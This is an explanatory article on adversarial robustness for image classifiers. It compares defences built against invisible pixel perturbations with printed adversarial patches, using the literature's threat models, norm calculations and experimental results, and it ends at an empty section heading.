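# Do defences against invisible image perturbations protect against printed adversarial patches?

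## What is the difference between an invisible perturbation and a printed patch?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "banana" or "stop sign". Training adjusts the weights of its neural network until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs. The trained classifier usually works well on new photographs of the same kind, but it can fail badly on an adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered to make it fail.

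An imperceptible perturbation is a change spread over a digital image and kept so small that people do not notice it. An adversarial patch is a confined region whose content the attacker chooses freely. The attacker can print the patch, stick it to an object and leave it for a camera to photograph. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) judged such visible attacks clearly more practical than imperceptible ones, but observed that defence research had concentrated on the imperceptible kind.

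### How an altered image misleads a network

Modern work on the subject starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a network that recognises objects well can give different labels to two pictures that people cannot tell apart. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network switch from the right label to a wrong one, and found such a change for every sample they tried. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

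Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a model's score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by a tiny amount and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds a little to the score, and over a hundred thousand pixels the total becomes large. Random noise mostly cancels out because it pushes some terms up and others down. NIST (2025),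 the US standards institute, mentions another possible explanation in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is that networks rely on features that predict the label but correspond to nothing in human perception.

A patch probably works differently. Brown, Mané and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that a photograph often contains several objects but the classifier must return a single label, so a network learns in training to pick out the most salient item. They believed, but did not separately test, that a patch fools the network by being more salient to it than any real object in the scene.

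### The two threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The usual threat model for imperceptible perturbations is

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and the threat model for a patch is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

In the upper formula, δ (delta) is a grid that holds one change for every pixel. The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the whole change as a single number, and ε (epsilon) is the norm bound, the largest size the attacker may use. In the lower formula, m is a mask of zeros and ones, p is the content of the patch, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the patch pixel replaces it where the mask is 1. The new value need not be close to the old one. An attacker limited by a small norm bound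 can therefore change the whole image only slightly, while an attacker limited by a mask can make any change within one region.

Three norms are common in this literature. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel by 3 brightness steps, lowers another by 4, and leaves the rest unchanged.

- L-infinity is the largest single change, here 4. A bound of 8 lets every pixel in the image move by up to 8 steps out of 255.
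- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, here the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. It can stay small when many pixels each change slightly.
- L0 is the number of changed pixels, here 2, and it ignores how far they moved.

Only L0, the number of changed pixels, describes a patch naturally. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) treats a patch as an L0 attack whose changed pixels must form one block. A square patch 42 pixels wide has an L0 size of 42², or 1,764, which is about 2% of the area of an image 299 pixels wide. The paper cites an earlier attack in which patches of this size, each made for a particular image, reduced accuracy on the large photograph collection ImageNet to 0%.

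Both threat models also require that the altered image still show what it showed before, because otherwise the "wrong" label might be correct. A small norm bound normally ensures this. With patches, the researcher has to ensure it, and Rao and colleagues did so by keeping the patch away from the central 10 × 10 pixels of the small images they used.

The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit images and see the system's outputs.

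### Invisible, unsuspicious and odd

Norms became the standard measure because a computer can calculate them, but they measure human perception rather badly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, yet for most images the change is large in any of these norms. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see, even though the change is small in the norm.

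Descriptions of attacks as "benign-looking" hide a further confusion, because the phrase can refer to three separate properties.

Gilmer and colleagues prefer to call an invisible alteration "indistinguishable", because a person comparing the original and altered images cannot tell which is which. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would strictly need this property and could not find a compelling example. Subtlety would often help attackers, since it might give them deniability or more time before discovery, but they could use a more visible alteration if a subtle one failed.

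An alteration may instead be visible but unsuspicious. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, give the definition of low suspiciousness that matters most for printed patches: the attack modifies only a small part of the object, and the modification resembles the ordinary "noise" of the real world. Stickers on a stop sign meet this definition because most people would take them for vandalism, but a printed poster covering the whole sign does not. People judge suspiciousness by what they expect stop signs to look like, so they don't need the original for comparison. Suspiciousness also depends on the setting, since the same stickers on an airport scanner would draw attention. The small area in the definition is therefore a proxy for low suspicion, much as the norm is a proxy for low visibility.

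Finally, an alteration may be visible and odd enough that a passer-by would notice it and perhaps wonder about it. Brown and colleagues doubted that this would always be a problem for an attacker. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who notice a garish sticker may take it for art.

None of these properties follows from the shape of the attack, because "patch" describes where the change lies, not how it looks. Brown and colleagues also made a version of their patch in a tie-dye pattern under a peace sign, and it remained effective much of the time. A naturalistic patch is similarly made to look like an ordinary picture or pattern so that it doesn't arouse suspicion. *IAP* (2025) describes patches whose content is itself hard to see.

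### From pixels to stickers, 2013 to 2018

The early attacks explain why defences took the form they did, although their success rates were measured on models that have long since been replaced. NIST traces the idea of misleading a classifier to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It credits Szegedy and colleagues, and a separate group led by Biggio, with the 2013 methods for attacking neural networks. For the next few years, most published attacks involved editing image files directly.

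Invisibility is a disadvantage in physical attacks. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) explained in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a change too faint for people to see may also be too faint for a camera sensor to register. An attacker who alters a road sign also cannot control the background behind it, whereas earlier digital attacks could change every pixel in the image.

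In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that caused a face recognition system to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the group later conceded that these first frames were conspicuous and produced more natural-looking ones.

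Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on stop signs, arranged to resemble graffiti so that the attack would "hide in the human psyche". They tested the attack on a classifier they had built, which was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

Both attacks were still fitted to something particular, a wearer's face or a sign. The patch that Brown and colleagues published in December 2017 was universal, a single printed sticker made without any knowledge of the scene and usable next to any object. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. However, on a phone application that the team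 had not designed the patch for, it worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Later work, described in *AdvScene* (2026), has extended physical attacks to object detectors and clothing.

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. The objection applies to stickers as well as to invisible changes. It is fair for stop signs, and a car needs to cope with missing signs anyway. It is weaker when the attacker wants the scene to look normal to the people in it, or when, as Brown and colleagues feared, one person makes a patch and many others download and print it.

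### Defences and how to score them

Defences fall into a few families, and some systems combine them.

- Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images, with their correct labels, produced during training.
- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer, which yields a guarantee within a computed L2 radius.
- Filtering processes the whole image before it reaches the model, for example by compression, blurring or added noise.
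- Purification is filtering that adds noise and then rebuilds the image with a generative model.
- Patch removal looks for the suspicious region and blanks it out or paints over it.
- A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within its threat model can change the answer on a given image. Randomized smoothing offers this for small L2 changes; Levine and Feizi offer it for patches up to a stated size, as does *PatchCleanser* (2021).

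NIST counts adversarial training and randomized smoothing among the few approaches that have proved resilient, but warns that both reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Any score for a defence therefore has at least two parts. Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is accuracy on unattacked images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images under a stated attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and under attack it still labels 360 of those correctly but none of the other 100. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate, the share of attacked cases that count as failures, is defined less consistently. Here it is 64% if the evaluator counts the 100 images that the model already got wrong as failures, and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out.

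Robust accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the attacker refines the patch. Rao and colleagues took a model trained on images with random patches pasted in and attacked it with patches at random locations. With the patch size fixed, the model's robust accuracy was 45.3% when the attack took 10 steps to refine each patch and 2.5% when it took 1,000.

For this reason, evaluators ask for an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. For instance, a defence that blurs images should be tested against an attacker who expects the blur. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and cites one group that circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

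Suppose an adaptive attacker has tried changes δ across the whole image, always with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and a defence has kept robust accuracy high. That result leaves open whether the defence also works on images in which a patch p has replaced everything under a mask m. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that such defences might not hold against larger, local changes. But a network that has learned to resist one attack could in principle have learned something useful against another. Wu and colleagues cite a precedent in malware detection, where training against norm-bounded changes produced robustness to attacks that a real adversary could carry out. By their own account, they were the first to test whether this also happens in deep networks for vision, using the eyeglass frames and the stop-sign stickers.

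## Why would robustness to small changes not cover a patch?

Every defence against imperceptible perturbations assumes some bound on the size of the change. Researchers may apply this bound to the attacked images they use in training, or assume it in the proof behind a robustness certificate. If a patch exceeds the bound, the defence may still protect against it, but only as a side effect.

### The size of a patch in each norm

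Take a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph amounts to 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each number move by about 0.031. The L2 size of the change is greatest when every number moves by the full amount:

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

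More generally, the L2 norm of any list of d numbers is at most √d times its L-infinity norm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses this inequality to extend its results from L2 to other norms.

Now paste in a patch 50 pixels wide and 50 high. It covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 numbers. Suppose that the root-mean-square change is 0.5, so that a typical number moves by half the available range. The L2 size is then

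√7,500 × 0.5 ≈ 43.3

This is about three and a half times the largest L2 change that the bound of 8/255 allows. A single pixel value can also go from 0 to 1, about 32 times the change the bound allows.

However, the patch is slightly smaller by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of all the changes.

| Measure | Perturbation at 8/255 | 50 × 50 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 0.031 | up to 1 |
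| Straight-line distance (L2) | up to 12.2 | 43.3 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | up to 4,722 | up to 3,750 |
| Pixels changed (L0) | up to 50,176 | 2,500 |

The patch differs from the invisible perturbation because its changes are concentrated in a small part of the image. Even if the patch were faint enough to have the same L2 size as the perturbation, with a root-mean-square change of 0.14, a typical pixel value inside it would still change by more than four times 8/255.

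### What adversarial training searches

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that Wu and colleagues later tested on stickers and eyeglass frames. The aim is to find

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ (theta) stands for the network's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each image, an attack searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

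The usual search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any value that has left the allowed set S back to the nearest allowed value. Under a bound of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 0.50 stays between 0.47 and 0.53 however many steps the search takes. The search therefore cannot produce a bright sticker on a dark table, so training never corrects the mistakes such a sticker would cause.

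Mądry and colleagues stated that the guarantee covers only changes in S. If the loss is low for every change in S, none of those changes fools the network. They also called projected gradient descent a "universal" adversary, conjecturing that a network that resists it would resist any other search of S that follows the gradients of the loss. This conjecture doesn't cover patch attacks, which search a different set of changes. They focused on L-infinity bounds and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

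*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) defines the set of patched images, which contains every image made by placing a patch with any content at any location. A 50 by 50 patch has 175 × 175, or 30,625, possible positions in the example photograph. This set overlaps with the set of small changes only where the patch changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The min-max objective works with either set, so researchers can train on patches to protect against them.

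### How far a smoothing guarantee reaches

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof, which makes its reach easier to calculate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make the noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every number in the image. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. They proved that the majority answer stays the same under every change with an L2 size below

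R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64.

In principle R could be enormous, because Φ⁻¹(pA) grows without limit as pA approaches 1. In practice the evaluator has to estimate pA from a finite number of copies. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the evaluator can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that pA is at least α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which gives

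pA ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 3.8. Since pB can be at most 1 − pA, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −3.8, and the radius is about 3.8σ in the best possible case, when the votes are unanimous.

With σ = 1, the guarantee reaches a radius of 3.8, but the patch in the example is at a distance of 43.3, more than 11 times as far. A radius of 3.8 would cover a change from black to white in only four whole pixels, and the patch has 2,500. Reaching 43.3 at this noise level would take more than 10^400 noisy copies. Using stronger noise instead would require σ of about 11 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and noise that strong would hide the photograph along with the patch. Purification faces this difficulty too.

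Accuracy already falls at much lower noise levels. Cohen and colleagues report that on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was 67% accurate and its guarantee held out to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the images. With σ = 1, it was 44% accurate and the guarantee held out to a radius of 3 on 12% of the images.

Levine and Feizi explain why smoothing protects only against small changes. It works because noisy copies of the original image largely overlap with noisy copies of the altered one, so the classifier casts similar votes on both. When the alteration is 43 times the standard deviation of the noise, there is practically no overlap.

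None of this proves that a patch will succeed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its majority answer, but it need not be the classifier in use. Adding a plain grey card to the corner of a photograph would usually be a change much longer than R too, and many classifiers would presumably still label the photograph correctly. The proof doesn't cover changes longer than R, so only a test against patches can show whether a classifier resists them.

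### Why not raise the bound?

Training with an ε large enough to cover every patch would set an objective that no useful classifier can meet. The L-infinity bound would have to be 1, since a patch may turn a black pixel white. This bound applies to each pixel separately and doesn't limit how many pixels change. With ε = 1, an attacker could therefore replace an entire photograph of a banana with a photograph of a toaster, and the correct answer in training would still be "banana".

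Useful classification becomes impossible well before ε reaches 1. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey rectangle, so a classifier can do no better than give the same label every time.

An L2 bound has a milder version of the problem. A bound of 43.3, just large enough for the example patch, would also let the attacker change every number in the photograph by about 28/255. Wu and colleagues had difficulty training classifiers against changes of around this size. Ordinary adversarial training made no progress with an L-infinity bound of 16/255. They got further by starting at 4/255 and doubling the bound in stages, but at 32/255 their stop-sign classifiers mislabelled more than 90% of unattacked images.

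The patch threat model avoids this by limiting the area of the change, so that most of the object normally stays in view.

### Robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another

Training against small changes could still help against patches by accident, or it could do harm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in one simple setting, a classifier cannot resist both spread-out and concentrated changes.

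In their setting, each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of evidence about it. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Many weak features are almost pure noise, but the average of each is shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label. Their sum then averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

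An attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400 and reverse its sign, but hardly affects the strong feature. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the spread-out attack and fails under the concentrated one, while a classifier that relies on the sum has the opposite weakness. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than answering +1 every time.

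They took this as a sign that the conflict may be common in more complex settings too, although they acknowledged that their example is much simpler than real data. The theorem also concerns small L1 changes, and a patch is not small in L1. It shows only that robustness to one kind of change can, in principle, reduce robustness to another.

Tramèr and Boneh also found a conflict in their experiments in the same paper, though a less complete one. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity bound of 4/255 and an L1 bound of about 7.8. A network trained on L-infinity attacks was 71.0% accurate under those attacks, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked on each image. Training on L1 attacks gave 53.1% on this combined test, and training on both gave 61.1%. An ordinary network scored 0%, so the L-infinity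 training gave a little protection against L1 attacks, but much less than it gave against L-infinity attacks.

Their work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, found one reason why robustness to small changes may not extend to larger ones. Most pixels in these images have the value 0. The network trained on L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 had learned filters that ignore a pixel until its value passes a threshold. An attacker who stayed within the bound could not activate most of these filters, but one who changed fewer pixels by larger amounts could. The network's accuracy was 91.4% under L-infinity attacks and 6.8% under the worst of L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks. A patch would also get past such a threshold, because it changes pixels by large amounts. Photographs rarely have so many pixels at exactly 0, so networks trained on them may not learn the same kind of filter, but the case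 shows how a defence can depend on the changes being faint.

### Experiments on larger photographs

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using the worked example's resolution of 224 by 224. They trained networks on a 100-class part of ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, and elastic warping. Training against one type sometimes gave partial robustness to another and sometimes reduced it. For example, training against stronger warping improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced accuracy under every other attack.

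They also found that the choice of attack sizes could create or hide a difference. A defence may appear to protect against a new attack if the evaluator tests only mild versions, but fail against stronger ones.

Later that year, Kang, Sun and colleagues added simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped noise pattern in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They measured each network's accuracy over six sizes of each attack and expressed it as a percentage of the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. The last column below averages these scores for six attacks not used in the networks' training.

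| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | L-infinity score | Average score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The L-infinity rows are further evidence against raising ε. As ε rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the L-infinity score rose by 16 points, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell by more than 10 points and clean accuracy fell by 13. An evaluator who looked only at the L-infinity score would have picked one of the worse networks against unforeseen attacks.

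Neither of these studies included a patch. The closest attack was snow, which covers many small regions with flakes, but the flakes are far more constrained than a patch with freely chosen content.

*Auto-ART* (2026) gives further evidence of this from tests of ten networks in RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Their average robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several norms than under L-infinity alone, and networks trained on L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn that available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes, which alter only a few pixels. When they varied the L-infinity bound, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking, so robustness at one size is a poor guide even to robustness at another size of the same attack.

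Some researchers train models against several norms at once. *S2O* (2026) claims the best result so far on CIFAR-10 for accuracy under the worst of three attacks, with bounds of up to 8/255 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. But a 5-by-5-pixel patch that changes every colour value by 0.5 would exceed all three bounds, with sizes of 0.5 in L-infinity, 4.3 in L2 and 37.5 in L1.

### The case for expecting some transfer

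Robust training could still plausibly help with patches. An ordinary network can rely on faint details that happen to predict the label. Adversarial training penalises this, because the attack can reverse such details within the bound. If the network learns to rely instead on larger, more stable features, such as an object's overall shape, small details might be less able to dominate its output, including those inside a patch.

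In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an L-infinity attack can lower the score for the correct label by at most ε times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. With ε = 8/255, that is 3.1% of the total. If the weights are spread evenly over the image, a patch that covers 5% of the image and moves each number there by 0.5 can lower the score by 2.5% of the total, which is less than the invisible perturbation can. Under these assumptions, training that defeats the perturbation would also defeat the patch.

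The conclusion changes if the weights are concentrated. If half the total weight lies under the patch, the patch can lower the score by 25% of the total, eight times as much as the perturbation. L-infinity training of a weighted sum penalises only the total weight, so it does not spread the weights out, and an attacker can look for the place where they are concentrated. Networks with small receptive fields, which judge an image piece by piece, address this concentration more directly. Real networks are close to weighted sums only for small changes, so the calculation is less reliable for a change as large as a patch.

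The best experimental support comes from L2 training. In the tests of unforeseen attacks by Kang and colleagues, it raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7 and improved resistance to every attack except fog. The attacks it helped against included snow, warping and the striped pattern, which look nothing like a small L2 change, so the networks had evidently learned something more general than resistance to the attack they trained on. But clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points, and the score was only about half of what training against each attack directly would give. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training doubled the computation and raised the score by only 0.2.

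## What happened when these defences were tested on patches?

Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training and randomized smoothing against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers, which they simulated by pasting them onto digital images. The attacker could see the network's internals and fill the frames or stickers with any pattern, but could not move them.

### Eyeglass frames on faces

The face experiment used 300 to 500 photographs of each of ten people. Without any defence, the network correctly identified the person in 98.94% of the 470 test photographs. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. Each attack adjusted the colours in the frames up to 300 times and succeeded if the network misidentified the person.

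Wu and colleagues trained networks against L-infinity changes of 4/255 and 8/255, and also tried curriculum training, the staged version described above, with bounds of up to 32/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 protected best against the frames, but accuracy still fell below 40% under strong attacks. Accuracy on unattacked photographs was below 70%, far lower than the original network's. Curriculum training generally preserved more accuracy on unattacked photographs but gave much less protection.

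Randomized smoothing failed almost completely on faces. At all three noise levels, its accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

### Stickers on stop signs

The defences did better on road signs. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the network had four layers. The network recognised 98.69% of signs across 16 types, and all 40 of the stop signs that Wu and colleagues then attacked.

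After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network recognised 25% of the stop signs. The best adversarially trained network, which used curriculum training up to 16/255, recognised 42.5%. A network smoothed with σ = 0.25 recognised 62.5%, averaged over five runs.

These gains are real but less certain than they look. With 40 signs in the test, the improvement from adversarial training amounts to seven signs. The figures also come from the best setting of each defence, and most of the other adversarially trained networks were at best marginally better than no defence.

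Smoothing probably helped because training on noisy images made the network less sensitive to the stickers, though nobody has proved that this effect will hold. The gain did not come from smoothing's guarantee, which covers only much smaller changes. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the guaranteed radius at σ = 0.25 is only about 0.6 at 99.9% confidence. A sticker that covers 5% of such a small image and changes each number by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 6.

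### The same defences against invisible changes

The networks may have done poorly because training against small changes is so difficult that they never became robust to anything, or because they became robust to invisible changes but not to patches. To find out which, Wu and colleagues also attacked the networks with the invisible changes that the defences were built for.

On faces, a 7-step L-infinity attack of size 8/255 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. A network with curriculum training up to 8/255 was 75.53% accurate under the same attack, and 69.36% accurate when the attack took 20 steps. Under L2 changes of size 3, the undefended network was 3.19% accurate and the smoothed network with σ = 1 was 82.98% accurate, although the same kind of smoothing had barely helped against eyeglass frames.

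The result was similar for road signs. With curriculum training up to 16/255, the network was 87.63% accurate under a 7-step attack of 8/255, compared with 33.80% for the undefended network.

The comparison is not perfectly matched, since the invisible attacks stopped at 20 steps and the frame attack could continue to 300. But none of the adversarially trained networks was particularly effective against the frames once that attack had passed 20 steps, so the extra steps cannot account for most of the difference. Wu and colleagues reported this control only for curriculum training and smoothing, not for the network that did best against the frames, which had ordinary adversarial training. Even so, the control makes it hard to argue that the defences had simply failed to learn. They had learned to resist small changes, but this gave limited protection against large ones.

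### Training on rectangles instead

If the wrong attack in training was the problem, a better-matched attack should fix it. Wu and colleagues kept the idea of adversarial training but replaced the small changes with a "rectangular occlusion attack". For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where it raises the network's loss most.
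2. Fix the rectangle there and use projected gradient descent to find a harmful pattern inside it. The bound is half the brightness range, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel black or white.
3. Train the network to give the correct label for the image with this rectangle in it.

Trying every position is slow, even though the search skips some pixels. A faster version first measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in each region, then tries the grey rectangle only in the 30 most sensitive places on a face or the 10 most sensitive places on a sign.

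The rectangles covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a sign. After training with the full search, the network recognised 90.5% of the attacked stop signs, compared with 42.5% for the best network trained on small changes. Its accuracy on clean images of all 16 kinds of sign was 92.51%, about six points below the undefended network. Training with the faster search gave a higher clean accuracy, 95.82%, but the network recognised only 84% of the attacked stop signs.

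Rectangle training also protected against the eyeglass frames much better than either conventional defence did. The model could not have memorised the frames' shape, because it was trained only on rectangles. Wu and colleagues found that the training also protected against patterns shaped like hearts, triangles and circles.

This is strong evidence for a mismatch of threat models. Both methods used the same data and networks, and both trained on the worst change they could find. They differed mainly in the set of changes they searched. Longer training does not explain rectangle training's advantage, since it made 5 passes through the images and conventional adversarial training made 30.

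Rectangle training, in turn, gave limited protection against invisible changes. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy on faces was 0% with or without it, while accuracy on signs rose from 24.65% to between 39% and 47%.

### Patches that work on any image

Wu and colleagues also tried Brown and colleagues' universal patch, placing it at random positions. The table shows each defence's percentage accuracy at its best setting, for patches covering 5%, 10% and 20% of the image.

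| Defence | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 33.1 |
| Curriculum training, 16/255 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 51.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.7 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 48.8 |
| Rectangle training | 98.7 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 72.3 |

Adversarial training made the face network more vulnerable to small patches. Wu and colleagues tested eight networks trained on small image changes, and all eight were less accurate than the undefended network when a patch covered 5% of the face. Lower accuracy on unpatched images doesn't fully explain this, because the network with curriculum training up to 4/255 was 97.89% accurate without a patch and 52.49% accurate with one. When patches covered 20% of the face, all eight were more accurate than the undefended network,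 though none reached 30% accuracy.

On signs, curriculum training up to 16/255 helped at every patch size, by 11 to 25 points. Since the same defence did harm in the other task, a result from one dataset is weak evidence about another.

Rectangle training was also limited by patch size. On faces, it worked well against patches somewhat larger than the training rectangles, but accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 24.2% when the patch grew from 20% to 25% of the image.

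Recognising ten faces or 16 kinds of sign is easy by current standards, and the sign network was tiny. The stickers were also simulated. Wu and colleagues argued that this made the test harder for the defence, since a printed sticker must still work despite changes of viewpoint and the limits of a printer. That argument does not establish whether results on digital images carry over to print.

### Ready-made patches and 127 networks

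Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tested far more networks on a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Making a patch for every network would have taken too much computation, so they made ten patches, each designed to fool three older networks at once, and reused them across networks. Each patch was the same size as the one in the worked example above and aimed at one label, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They pasted each patch onto 5,000 images with random shifts and rotations.

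They tested 127 networks and gave detailed results for 15, in five groups of three. The table shows the average results for each group.

| Group | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with patch (%) | Patch's chosen label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks used to make the patches | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 |
| Other ordinary networks | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 |
| Trained on varied or altered images | 67.3 | 43.9 | 5.0 |
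| Trained on much more data | 79.5 | 66.9 | 4.7 |

Adversarial training seems to have reduced the harm done by the patches. The adversarially trained networks lost 14.5 points of accuracy, while the ordinary networks that weren't used to make the patches lost 23.6. In the analysis of all 127 networks, the adversarially trained ones were also more accurate on patched images than their accuracy on clean images would predict. Pintor and colleagues concluded that the training helped against patches, though less clearly than against the small changes it was designed for.

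The benefit disappears for someone choosing a network, because the adversarially trained networks were 11 points less accurate than the ordinary ones on clean images and still slightly less accurate with the patch present. The networks trained on much more data were the most accurate both with and without the patch, although one of the three fell from 73.5% to 50.7%. These group averages are a rough guide, because the networks also differ in design. All three adversarially trained networks use a design called ResNet-50, and none of the three ordinary ones does.

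The near-zero figure in the last column may be low because the patches were not made for the robust networks, so it doesn't show that robust training stops an attacker from choosing the label. Even among ordinary networks, the patches produced their chosen label 43.2% of the time on the networks they were made for, but only 7.1% of the time on others. A patch designed against a robust network could do much better. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that attacking each network directly would measure its robustness more accurately, and they present their benchmark as a quick preliminary check. A low score on it is evidence against a defence, but a high score doesn't show that the defence would withstand a patch designed against it.

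The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Pintor and colleagues found a modest relative benefit against patches made to fool other networks, while Wu and colleagues found results ranging from harm to moderate benefit against attacks designed for the defended networks themselves. Neither found protection close to what the defences offer against small changes.

### Image encoders and printed words

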